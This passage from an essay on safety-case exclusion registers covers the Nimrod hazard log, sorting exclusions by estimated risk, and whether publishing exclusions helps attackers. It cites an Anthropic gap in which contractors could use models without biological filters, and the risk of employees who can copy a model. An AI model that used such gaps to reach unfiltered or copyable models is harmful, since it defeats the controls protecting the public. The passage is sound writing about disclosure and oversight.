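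Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod aircraft found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards in the log open and another 30% unclassified when it presented its work as finished. The log showed this unfinished work, but the customer accepted the contractor's work without learning how much remained.

### Long lists and helpful disclosures

A station with 300 conditions of use might have as many exclusions in its register, and few people will read 300 entries with care. If each entry includes an estimate of the risk left out, the owner can sort the register by risk and put the ten largest exclusions on one page, along with the total for the rest. Software can flag entries that have expired or crossed their thresholds. Entries without an estimate should go near the top, or authors will have a reason to leave that field blank.

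Another objection is that attackers could use a published list of exclusions to find weaknesses. This is a good reason not to publish everything. If Anthropic had announced in 2025 that contractors could use its models without biological filters, someone might have applied for a job with one of its vendors to get that access.

Most entries are less useful to an attacker than that. An entry such as "This case doesn't cover employees who can copy the model" reveals an obvious danger, and the company can keep the employees' names and the weaknesses in their access controls in the private version. It can show that version to a regulator or reviewer immediately, then publish the details of the weaknesses once it has fixed them. Anthropic, for example, closed the gap in its contractor platforms in April and described it publicly in August.
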